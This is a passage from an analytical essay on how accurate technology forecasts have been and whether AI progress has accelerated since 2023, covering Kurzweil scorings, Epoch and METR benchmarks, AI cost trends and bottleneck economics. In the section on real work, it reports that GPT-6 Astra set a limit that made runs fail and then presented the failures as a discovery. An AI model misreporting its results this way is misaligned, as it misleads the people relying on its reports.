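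Even a perfect forecast of a technology's performance may be of little help in predicting how people will use it. Kurzweil predicted in 1999 that most teaching and most meetings would be remote by 2019. Both predictions were false in 2019 and came true in 2020 because of a pandemic, although the necessary technology had been available for years. A report by the US National Academies similarly notes that disruptive technologies may exist for many years before they have their effect. *Futurism's Track Record*, which gives one reader's impressions of many old predictions rather than a systematic count, found that futurists were fairly good at judging what would become feasible but often expected it too soon. They showed little ability to predict its long-term social consequences.

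### Scoring Kurzweil

Kurzweil has published more predictions with specific dates than most futurists, and several groups have scored them. In *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013), Stuart Armstrong took 172 predictions about 2009 from Kurzweil's 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. Nine volunteers rated them on a five-point scale from true to false, with "cannot decide" in the middle, and volunteers from another website rated them separately. In 2020 Armstrong repeated the exercise with 34 volunteers and 105 statements about 2019 from the same book.

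| Who scored | Predictions | True or weakly true | False or weakly false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil | 108 about 2009 | 94% | 6% |
| Nine volunteers | 172 about 2009 | 42% | 46% |
| Second group of volunteers | 172 about 2009 | 30% | 57% |
| 34 volunteers | 105 about 2019 | about 24% | about 65% |

By Kurzweil's own count, 89 of his 108 predictions, or 82%, were entirely correct by the end of 2009. His 94% figure also includes 13 that he called "essentially correct", by which he meant that they would come true within a few years. The remaining 6% includes three that he called partially correct.

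Most of the gap between Kurzweil's score and the volunteers' scores comes from how they read the predictions. John Rennie gives examples in *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* (IEEE Spectrum, 2010). Kurzweil had predicted that three-dimensional chips would be common in 2009, and he counted this as correct because, he said, many if not most new chips used vertical stacking. But according to a 2008 market survey, such chips would reach only about 25% of the memory market and 6% of the rest by 2015. He also defended his prediction about displays in eyeglasses by saying he had never claimed they would be common, but a prediction that a single product can fulfill is a weak one.

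The volunteers' assessment also had weaknesses. They may not have known about new products in niche markets, and they split up Kurzweil's text differently from him, so one mistake could count several times. The 42% success rate is also hard to judge because nobody knows what an informed person would have scored by guessing in 1999. That rate is poor for predictions like "computers will get smaller" but excellent for surprising inventions, and Kurzweil's book contained both.

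Kurzweil made both sets of predictions at the same time, one for ten years ahead and the other for twenty. The fall from 42% to 24% therefore shows only that his accuracy fell with distance, not that faster change made the future harder to predict. He also typically expected things too soon, as with virtual reality, which accounted for many of the clearest failures. If technology had advanced faster than he imagined, we would expect him to have predicted things too late.

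Some critics suspect that futurists choose dates to suit themselves. In 1993 the computer scientist Pattie Maes listed colleagues at MIT who had predicted that people would be able to copy their minds into computers. The dates tended to fall around each forecaster's seventieth birthday, early enough to save them from death. Kevin Kelly later named this pattern the Maes–Garreau law, though the evidence for it was anecdotal.

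Armstrong and Kaj Sotala tested the idea in 2012 on 95 predictions about AI and found that the predicted dates were scattered from well before to well after the predictors' expected deaths. This refutes the version in which people expect AI at the very end of their lives. Kelly claimed only that most favourable predictions fall within the predictor's lifetime, and the wide scatter is less decisive evidence against that.

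### Older forecasts

Larger collections of forecasts also show accuracy falling as predictions reach further ahead. *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) tested nine attributes of past forecasts and found that only the method and the time span significantly affected accuracy. It counted a forecast as correct if the event happened within 30% of the forecast's time span, so a prediction made ten years ahead could be off by three years and one made twenty years ahead by six. Even with this wider margin for distant dates, only 14% of forecasts more than ten years ahead were correct, compared with 38 or 39% of shorter ones.

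Quantitative forecasting methods did better than qualitative ones. Fye and colleagues also found that events came earlier than forecast about as often as they came later, so technology as a whole wasn't advancing faster than forecasters expected.

Other studies report much higher accuracy over even longer periods. *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) collected 81 forecasts about 2020 from five sources, one of them a novel. Ten senior US Army scientists judged them, giving partial credit to forecasts that were half right. A later paper by the same researchers, *How accurate is forecasting of military technologies?* (2025), put the accuracy at 76% or better.

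The gap between 14% and 76% comes largely from the scoring rules. Kott and Perconti asked only whether a technology would exist by 2020. They accepted a tested prototype anywhere in the world and did not penalize early arrival. They also excluded predictions too vague to judge and treated statements that something might become possible as predictions that it would. Fye and colleagues required an event to happen near a stated year. Together, the studies suggest that people can often predict decades ahead what will become possible, but are much worse at predicting when.

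The best-known test case is *The Year 2000*, a 1967 book by the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener, which listed a hundred technical innovations as very likely by the end of the century. Muehlhauser (2017) judged that they expected 90 to 95% of the innovations to happen, but about 45% did. In *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, Albright (2002) divided the list by field. About 80% of the forecasts in computing and communication were correct, compared with less than half in every other field.

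So over those 33 years, the fastest-moving field was the easiest to predict. Albright attributes this to steady trends of improvement in the underlying technologies, which fits Farmer and Lafond's formula. But fast progress also makes a prediction that something will exist by a given date more likely to come true. Someone who predicts ten new kinds of computer will get more of them right if computing advances quickly, even without special insight.

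Luke Muehlhauser later came to doubt that we can learn much from such records. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019), he complained that old forecasts are often too vague to judge and rarely state how confident the forecaster was. Researchers also usually lack a simple baseline, such as an extended trend line, so they can't tell whether the forecasters did well or merely made easy predictions. He preferred the work of the psychologist Philip Tetlock, whose experts answered precise questions with stated probabilities. Their forecasts for three to five years ahead were less accurate than those for one or two, though the decline was smaller than Muehlhauser had expected. The questions concerned politics and economics, so the results are weak evidence about technology.

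### Recent forecasts of AI

Forecasters of AI now state probabilities and agree in advance on how to score them, which addresses most of Muehlhauser's complaints. Between June and October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 people about risks from AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. Some were experts in these subjects, and others were "superforecasters", people with outstanding records on earlier questions. By mid-2025 the answers to 38 of the questions were known. According to *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the two groups were about equally accurate overall.

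AI improved faster than both groups expected. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that language models scored much higher than expected on tests of competition mathematics, general knowledge and reading comprehension. According to the institute's 2025 summary, experts had given these three outcomes probabilities of 21%, 25% and 44%, and superforecasters underestimated progress even more. In a separate study, most experts thought AI would not cross one threshold relevant to biological risk until 2030, but it crossed it in early 2025.

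None of the three benchmark scores was wildly improbable by the experts' estimates. The errors all went in the same direction, but the three questions were related, since all were about language models, so the errors are closer to one surprise than to three independent ones.

Forecasts for a single year did better. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) collected predictions from 421 people between late November 2024 and January 2025. The AI Futures Project later reported that their combined forecast was about right on benchmark scores, too low on AI companies' revenue growth, and too high on how much the public would care about AI. Ajeya Cotra, who writes about AI forecasting, reported in Planned Obsolescence that her own answers had been somewhat too optimistic about benchmarks and much too low on revenue.

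These forecasters predicted how well AI would perform on tests more accurately than how much customers would pay for it or how voters would react. They were forecasting only one year ahead, after two years of surprisingly rapid progress. The 2022 forecasters were looking almost three years ahead, and they answered just before ChatGPT appeared. We therefore can't tell how much of the improvement came from the shorter span and how much from people learning to expect faster progress.

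Some forecasts erred in the other direction. In April 2025 a group of researchers published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research within a few years. By December, according to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), improvements to their model had pushed back their median date for the full automation of coding by three to five years. The change came mostly from how they modelled the automation of AI research, and less from new evidence about AI. Their model is much more detailed than the feedback equations discussed earlier, but as with those equations, a modest change in an assumption about the feedback loop can move the date by years.

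Even forecasts one year ahead often fail when they concern specific events. The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, has graded 69 of its own predictions from 2018 to 2025, counting 33 as correct, 13 as partly correct and 23 as wrong. Because the predictions are self-chosen, the 48% success rate depends heavily on how bold they are. Evidence of overconfidence is a better reason for humility than any single wrong prediction. In *Forecasting AI 2025 Update*, Carlini (2025) put thirty questions about AI to readers of his website and concluded that people are probably overconfident.

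AI might also help people forecast further ahead. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute reported that AI systems had matched superforecasters on ForecastBench, a test of predictions about future events. Dominus (2026), in *The copier line*, disputes how much this shows. On questions taken from prediction markets, the test gives forecasters the current market price. Of the entrants with enough results to judge, 442 did worse than they would have by repeating that price, and none did reliably better. AI may now forecast about as well as the best human forecasters, but there is no evidence yet that it can forecast further ahead than they can.

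### Have horizons shrunk over the decades?

No study has shown that forecasts of technology have become less accurate over time. A good test would compare forecasts made in different decades, on similar subjects and over the same time span, and score them all by the same rule. If Vinge's account is right, ten-year forecasts from the 2010s should be less accurate than those from the 1970s.

Fye and colleagues' collection of forecasts might have allowed such a comparison, but the year a forecast was made was not one of the nine attributes they tested, according to New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026). Kurzweil's two sets of predictions date from the same year, and the careful AI surveys only go back to 2022. Modis's competing milestone forecasts don't help either, because people disagree about what counts as a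 milestone.

Wagenvoort, Lafond and colleagues (2026), in *Universality and predictability of technology diffusion*, compared how 120 mature technologies spread, from canals to mobile phones, and found that their S-curves had very similar shapes. Once a technology had reached 5% of its eventual use, their method could typically forecast its later spread to within a factor of two, even decades ahead. This is some indirect evidence that technological change has not become fundamentally less predictable since the age of canals, because if it had, a single curve shouldn't work so well for both canals and mobile phones.

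However, all 120 technologies had succeeded and matured, so a forecaster would first have to know that a new technology won't fail. Forecasts for technologies that are still growing are also much less precise than a factor of two. For solar power in 2050, Wagenvoort and colleagues give a 90% range of 18 to 290 petawatt-hours a year, a sixteenfold difference.

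## What AI progress since 2023 shows

AI is the most likely place to find an acceleration that the longer records of chips, drugs and national output don't show. The acceleration thesis requires AI both to improve at a rising rate and to speed up other technologies. The first can happen without the second. For example, computing per dollar grew much faster after 1985 than in the decade before, but airliners didn't get faster.

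### Putting many tests on one scale

AI researchers measure progress with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks. Each is useful for only a few years, because early models get nearly everything wrong and later ones get nearly everything right. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) avoids this problem by combining 41 benchmarks. Epoch AI links them using models that were tested on more than one. If models that score 90% on an old benchmark score only 20% on a new one, the new one must be harder, and Epoch can estimate by how much.

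The usual equation for this is an S-curve:

expected score = 1/(1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

*C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and *a* measures how sharply scores rise as capability passes difficulty. The scale's zero point and unit size are arbitrary. On Epoch's scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) has 130 points and GPT-5 (August 2025) has 150.

Under this equation, each extra point multiplies the odds of a right answer on a given benchmark by the same factor. If ten points triple the odds, a model that gets half the questions right would get 75% after gaining ten points, 90% after twenty, and 96% after thirty. The ECI is therefore a logarithmic scale, like the Elo ratings of chess programs, and a straight line on it means the odds are growing exponentially.

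### The slope changed in 2024

In September 2024 OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. Developers train these models heavily with reinforcement learning, in which a program rewards the model for correct results. Epoch AI fitted separate trend lines to record-setting non-reasoning and reasoning models. The line for non-reasoning models rises by 6 points a year, and the line for reasoning models rises by 14.

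The next table uses Epoch's scores. I calculated the last column from the two end points, so it differs slightly from the fitted slopes.

| Model | Released | ECI | Points gained per year since the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126 | |
| o1-mini | September 2024 | 137 | 7 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | 15 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162 | 15 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 174 | about 27 |

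The pace of progress roughly doubled in 2024 and then held steady for almost two years. The last row might be the start of a second increase. Epoch's trend line, fitted to models up to June 2026, predicted a record of about 168 in mid-November, with a 90% range of 164 to 174. Fable 5.2 scored at the top of that range. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, call the score "just one data point". OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra has since roughly matched it, which makes it less likely that the score was a fluke.

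The scores can shift by a few points. Bogaart and colleagues put the previous record, set by GPT-6 Astra, at 169, while Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* puts it at 166. Epoch AI also changed its scoring method shortly before Fable 5.2 appeared, though this moved recent models' scores by only about a point on average. The date of the 2024 break is also uncertain. An earlier Epoch analysis placed it in April 2024, before any reasoning model was on sale, with the slope rising from about 8 points a year to about 15.

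Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight curves, including an exponential and a hyperbola, to the early data on four measures of AI capability and scored them on how well they predicted the next six months. On three of the measures (the ECI, METR's time horizon and an index of mathematics tests), the best fit was two straight lines with a jump between them, the later line being two to three times steeper. Several curves that bend continuously did almost as well. Nagy and colleagues found much the same for a century of information technology.

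The fourth measure, based on unusual machine-learning puzzles called WeirdML, showed no acceleration. A model gets only five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools, and developers haven't trained models for these conditions. But the data included only about a year from before reasoning models, so the measure could easily have missed a change.

### The time horizon

To calculate a model's time horizon, METR first has people attempt the same software tasks and uses their times as a measure of difficulty. If t is the time a task takes a person, the chance that a given model succeeds is roughly

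P = 1/(1 + (t/h)^b),

where h is the model's horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, and b measures how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If h is four hours and b is 1, the model completes 80% of one-hour tasks and 20% of sixteen-hour tasks. Insisting on 80% reliability would therefore cut this model's horizon from four hours to one.

The horizon has also grown faster since 2024. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) estimates that it doubled about every 210 days over the long run, every 185 days in 2024 and every 135 days in 2025. Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, had a horizon of about five hours. Ten weeks later, Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours, according to *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). But the 95% interval for that figure ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, because the model could already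 do almost everything in the test.

METR has since added much longer and more open-ended tasks. But Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that measurement is getting harder. Few people will attempt tasks that take weeks, so METR has to estimate more of the human completion times.

The blogger ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowing for errors in the figures for how long tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times could make every horizon 2.3 times too long or too short. METR's data are therefore better evidence that the horizon doubles every few months than that it is 12 hours.

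*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that going from tasks that take people 3 minutes to tasks that take 30 minutes is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Between 2 and 30 minutes, tasks that take people longer are hardly any harder for AI. The leading models passed through that range in 2023 and 2024, so doubling their time horizons was easier then. The doublings in 2025 were harder but came sooner, so METR's chart of time horizons probably understates how much progress sped up.

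### What a steeper line proves

The slope of the ECI trend line more than doubled in 2024, and the choice of units does not explain the change. The slope would still have more than doubled if Epoch had given GPT-5 a score of 1,500 instead of 150. Any exponential curve gets steeper on ordinary axes, but that does not explain the change either, because the ECI scale is already logarithmic.

But the spacing of the scale depends on the S-curve equation and on which benchmarks people have written. Going from 160 to 170 is not necessarily as large an improvement outside the tests as going from 130 to 140. Stretching the lower part of the scale and squeezing the upper part could straighten the bent line without changing the order of the models.

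The choice of tests matters more. The three measures on which progress sped up consist largely of mathematics and programming, where a computer can check an answer and reinforcement learning therefore works best. An index of such tests would show faster progress even if AI had improved at a constant rate at everything else. The steeper slope is good evidence that models improved faster at computer tasks with checkable answers, but weak evidence about intelligence in general.

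Progress is uneven even within the index. Lee reports that GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 on the mathematics benchmarks but trailed Claude Fable 5.1 on software engineering, 164 to 167. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes a benchmark based on a complex board game, and the results suggest that AI still struggles to learn from experience over repeated attempts.

### Thirteen times cheaper each year

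The cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen faster than the cost of any other technology with good cost records. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) found that, across five benchmarks, the lowest cost of reaching a given score fell by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025, scoring 75% on a doctoral-level science exam could have cost 30 cents a question with o3-mini or a closely related model. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for 0.04 cents a question.

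They describe this 13-fold annual fall in price as six times faster than the fall in the cost of computing. The comparison uses logarithmic rates, so it implies that a dollar bought about 53% more computing each year (the sixth root of 13 is 1.53). Better chips can therefore explain only about a sixth of the decline in logarithmic terms. Most of the rest must come from more efficient models and software, or from lower profit margins.

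Roodman and Bye think that costs have been falling at roughly the same rate since late 2021. A constant percentage fall, however fast, is exponential progress and not evidence of acceleration. For any one level of performance, the decline slows over time, from 75-fold a year at first to less than fivefold a year two years later. They suggest that prices fall fastest at first because the first company to reach a new level can briefly charge a premium, which competition then removes.

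A commenter on the article pointed out that prices may also have fallen further than costs, because investors have let AI companies sell at a loss. Another expected the cost of finished work to fall much more slowly than the cost of answers, since someone still has to check the work and retry the failures.

### Is AI speeding up AI?

AI models began to improve faster even as hardware growth slowed. Bogaart and colleagues report that new AI computing capacity was growing about sixfold a year in 2023 and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since. This suggests that new training methods sped up progress, although companies may also have devoted more of their chips to the leading models.

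AI's own contribution to AI research is harder to measure. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to make a model-training script run faster, with help from either Claude Opus 4.6 or Fable 5, which was released four months later. Those using Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the level that the others reached in eight, so they worked about 1.8 times as fast. But this was a pilot with one well-defined task, and it compared two AI models rather than work with and without AI. When a METR trial in early 2025 did make that second comparison, experienced programmers took 19% longer with AI, though they believed it had made them faster.

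A heavily redacted METR study in November 2026 suggested that AI might be doubling the pace of AI progress at Anthropic, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The increase from 15 ECI points a year to about 27 after June 2026 is roughly what a doubling would produce, but a single unusually good model would produce the same increase. A doubling that happened only once would also make progress faster without making it keep accelerating.

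METR's newest tests also suggest that AI is bad at choosing what to work on, which is an important part of research. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning is hard to apply to choosing research problems because it can take years to find out whether a choice was good.

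### Mathematics, code and laboratories

Mathematics is the clearest case of AI speeding up another field. In November 2026, Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the prime numbers that had been open since 1859. The proof is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. *AI #196* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic then used Claude to shorten the proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. Google's AI has also produced major proofs.

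It is hard to name a more impressive result than AI's progress in mathematics, which few people expected in 2023. But mathematics also has fewer obstacles than any other science. Mathematicians don't need laboratories, volunteers or building permits, and a computer can check within hours whether a proof is correct. Fast progress in mathematics shows how much thinking AI can now do, but not how quickly a field will advance when it has to wait for experiments, human trials or construction.

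Stewart (2026) reports in *The Epoch Brief* that OpenAI's internal spending on coding agents has soared and that the share of people who use AI nearly every day has more than doubled. Biologists now say they use language models almost as much as specialised tools such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. They use language models mostly for reading, writing and programming, so they save time on desk work rather than on lab experiments.

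### Work that would not pass

In a more demanding test, Epoch gave AI models work its own staff do, such as planning research projects and designing charts, and graded the results by the standard it expects of employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best models in the October 2026 round met 65% of the requirements on average. Hong and colleagues say that a manager would have rejected or sent back the work on every task. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer, then presented the failures as an important discovery about the models it was testing.

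A month later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models, including the two that top the ECI, met the standard on any task. A record score on the index therefore doesn't mean a model can do a researcher's job unaided. In the October round, Hong and colleagues had found that the models did better at clearly defined work, such as programming and data analysis, than at open-ended work that needed judgment.

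An AI can fail every task and still be useful, because the standard is all or nothing and work that meets two-thirds of the requirements can save an employee time. Epoch had removed a simple charting task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it at the first attempt, so the remaining tasks are by design ones AI hasn't mastered. The tasks also come from only one organisation, which is a small sample.

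In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) found a similar gap inside the AI companies. He compared the time horizons that benchmarks imply with figures from OpenAI and Google on the tasks their staff give to AI. At 80% reliability, the benchmark horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. At OpenAI, the gap widened between June and October 2026. Part of the gap may come from his method, since he estimated the benchmark horizons by converting ECI scores, but the conversion error would have to be very large to explain all of it.

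In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026), who studies how people use AI at work, is more positive. He thinks the best models are almost as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks on a computer, with gaps that have become harder to describe. He adds that this leaves out physical work and most jobs, in which using a computer is one task among many.

### Where progress is slow

In fields outside computing, the evidence of a speed-up is much weaker. Many of the best figures end in 2024 or 2025, before the strongest models were released, so they can show how slow progress in these fields has been but not whether AI has begun to change it.

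Drug companies have used AI to design molecules for about a decade. A 2024 study by Madura Jayatunga and colleagues found that 80 to 90% of AI-discovered molecules passed the first phase of human trials, well above the industry average. In the second phase, which tests whether a drug works, about 40% passed, close to the average. Insilico Medicine, one of the pioneers, took about 18 months to go from choosing a biological target for a lung disease to picking a molecule, a step that usually takes several years. In 2025 it published results from a trial of 71 patients, but the drug still needed larger trials, and designing a drug with AI does not shorten the time needed to follow patients.

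Construction productivity was falling before AI arrived. Austan Goolsbee and Chad Syverson, economists at the University of Chicago, found that output per American construction worker was about 40% lower in 2020 than in 1970. Better software for architects won't do much to reduce delays from planning disputes or bad weather.

Electricity supply has become a constraint on AI. Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found that a typical American power project completed in 2023 took almost five years from requesting a grid connection to completion, compared with less than two years for one completed in 2008. Data centres can be built in a year or two, so their owners have turned to on-site gas turbines and to restarting closed reactors.

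Robots matter most for the acceleration thesis because they could remove the other physical delays. Factories around the world installed about 553,000 industrial robots in 2022 and 542,000 in 2024, according to the International Federation of Robotics, so installations did not boom during what were then AI's best years. Driverless taxis have grown faster. Waymo went from about 50,000 paid rides a week in May 2024 to 250,000 in April 2025, after more than fifteen years of development. Its growth shows that a physical technology can spread fast once it works, but getting it to work may take a long time.

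National productivity would show the combined effect. Brynjolfsson estimated that US productivity grew 2.7% in 2025, but that is only one year, and the rate is only a little above the average during the computer-driven revival of 1996 to 2004. Even if AI is responsible, rather than some older cause, part of the growth may come from heavy investment, because output per hour also rises when companies buy more equipment, and they have been buying data centres on a huge scale.

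### The bottleneck argument

In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Aghion, Jones and Jones explain why a powerful technology can have little effect on economic growth. They build on William Baumol's observation that a string quartet takes as many hours of work to perform as it did in Beethoven's day. When some tasks become very productive and people still need the others, the slow tasks absorb a growing share of money and labour. Growth then depends mainly on the essential tasks that are hard to improve.

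If AI speeds up a share s of the work in a project by a factor of k and the rest takes as long as before, the project takes (1 − s) + s/k of its former time. For example, if design takes 30% of a project and becomes 100 times faster, the project takes 0.7 + 0.003, or 70.3%, of its former time, so it goes only about 1.4 times faster overall.

| Share of the work that AI speeds up | That part 10 times faster | 100 times faster | Instant |
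|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.4 times | 1.4 times | 1.4 times |
| 90% | 5.3 times | 9.2 times | 10 times |
| 99% | 9.2 times | 50 times | 100 times |

In the first row, it hardly matters whether AI makes design ten times faster or instant. Automating another step would do more to speed up the project. A capability index can therefore rise steeply while productivity stays flat, as long as the new abilities go into steps that AI had already made fast.

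For a whole economy, the result depends on how easily one kind of work can stand in for another. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. With everything else held fixed, output rises by a factor of

((1 − s) + s·k^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1)).

When σ is one half, this is the formula for the project. As σ approaches 1, the formula becomes k^s, and the same hundredfold improvement in 30% of the work multiplies output by 4 instead of 1.4. When σ is above 1, output can grow without limit as the machine improves, even if the machine does only some of the work. Much of the disagreement about AI and growth is therefore about the value of σ, which nobody has measured for a technology like AI.

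Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti quantify the argument in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, using the history of automation in the United States. In their model, machines gradually take over tasks in both research and production, and growth accelerates. But output is only about 4% higher in 2040 than it would have been without the acceleration, and about 19% higher in 2060, because the tasks that people still do limit total output. Because Jones and Tonetti calibrate the model on past automation, they assume that AI will take over new tasks at roughly the historical pace, which accelerationists dispute.

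They reply that AI may automate the remaining steps too. The table partly supports them. Going from 90% of the work to 99% multiplies the maximum speed-up by ten, so most of the gain comes at the end, and years of modest results would not be evidence that full automation was far away. Aghion, Jones and Jones accept the limiting case. In their model, if technology keeps improving and machines do every task in producing goods, growth rises without bound, which they call a Type I explosion.

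AI could also reduce the number of times a slow step has to be repeated, even if each repetition takes as long as before. If one in ten drugs that enter human trials reaches patients, a company has to test ten candidates, on average, for each success. If better predictions raised the success rate to one in five, it would have to test only five. Early results for AI-designed molecules are consistent with an improvement of about that size, provided the molecules do no worse than other drugs in the later phases.

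I think the bottleneck argument is right about the next few years. Some steps remain slow, so a large improvement in AI needn't immediately produce a large improvement in everything else. But those steps are slow with present machines, and robots that could build, test and repair would remove many of them at once, so I think the argument is little help in predicting the long run.

### Normal technology, or a century in a decade?

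Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists known for criticising exaggerated claims about AI, give the fullest account of slow change in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, so they expect AI to transform the economy, but over decades. They distinguish between progress in AI methods, the development of useful products, and adoption. They argue that each moves at its own pace, and that fast progress in methods doesn't speed up adoption much.

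Narayanan and Kapoor's main precedent is the electrification of factories. Owners who replaced a steam engine with an electric motor gained little at first. The large gains came about forty years after the first power stations, when owners built new factories with a motor for each machine and a layout that suited the work. Narayanan and Kapoor expect organisations to take a similar time to reorganise around AI. They expect even more caution where mistakes are dangerous, and cite a widely used hospital program for predicting sepsis that missed two-thirds of cases. They also doubt the headline figures for adoption. In a 2024 survey, 40% of American adults had used generative AI, but it assisted only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

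The philosopher Will MacAskill and his colleague Fin Moorhouse take almost the opposite view in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), published by Forethought. They think a decade with roughly as many discoveries and inventions as the past hundred years will more likely than not begin within a couple of decades. Human research effort grows by about 4% a year. They estimate that AI's capacity for research has been growing about 25-fold a year, counting larger models, better algorithms and more chips to run the models on. Once AI as a whole can do as much research as people can, it would soon do far more, even if its capacity then grew much more slowly.

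MacAskill and Moorhouse forecast a century of progress in a decade, and the earlier equation for research shows how much effort that needs. Suppose that β, the measure of how quickly ideas get harder to find, is 3, and that technology improves by 1.5% a year. If research effort then doubled every year for ten years, it would grow about a thousandfold and bring about 94 years of progress at the old rate. The 25-fold yearly growth that MacAskill and Moorhouse start from would supply far more effort than that. Diminishing returns alone therefore don't defeat the forecast, but it fails if research effort also has to include laboratories, patients and factories that can't double every year. They acknowledge this problem and answer that AI would choose better experiments, rely more on simulation and eventually run robots.

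The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is consistent with both positions. MacAskill and Moorhouse would expect such results early on. Narayanan and Kapoor never claimed that AI methods would improve slowly, and their argument depends on obstacles that don't exist in mathematics. According to Newsroom America, Kapoor told MIT Technology Review that he was not surprised to see models fall short on open-ended tasks.

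Several other observations would separate them:

- **Productivity.** A century of progress at 1.5% a year, squeezed into a decade, means growth of about 15% a year. If American productivity is still growing by 1 to 3% a year in the early 2030s, after AI has spread to most offices, that would favour Narayanan and Kapoor. A few consecutive years above 5% would be outside anything in Gordon's record and would favour MacAskill and Moorhouse.
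- **Drugs.** Faster design alone would fill the early trials with candidates. A large rise in the number of effective new drugs approved each year, or a much shorter time from first human trial to approval, would show that AI had got past the bottleneck.
- **Robots.** Installations that doubled every year or two, in building and maintenance as well as in factories, would undermine the claim that the physical world sets the pace. Another decade near half a million a year would support it.
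- **Ordinary work.** If the length of the tasks that AI companies can hand over to AI begins to double as quickly as the benchmark horizon, the gap that Naam found will stop growing.

The last of these should give the earliest answer, because AI companies adopt their own tools first and face few regulators. If AI can't speed up messy work at these companies, it is unlikely to do so soon in a hospital or on a building site. OpenAI's figures from June to October 2026 favoured Narayanan and Kapoor's view, but they cover only four months and end before Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra reached the top of the index.
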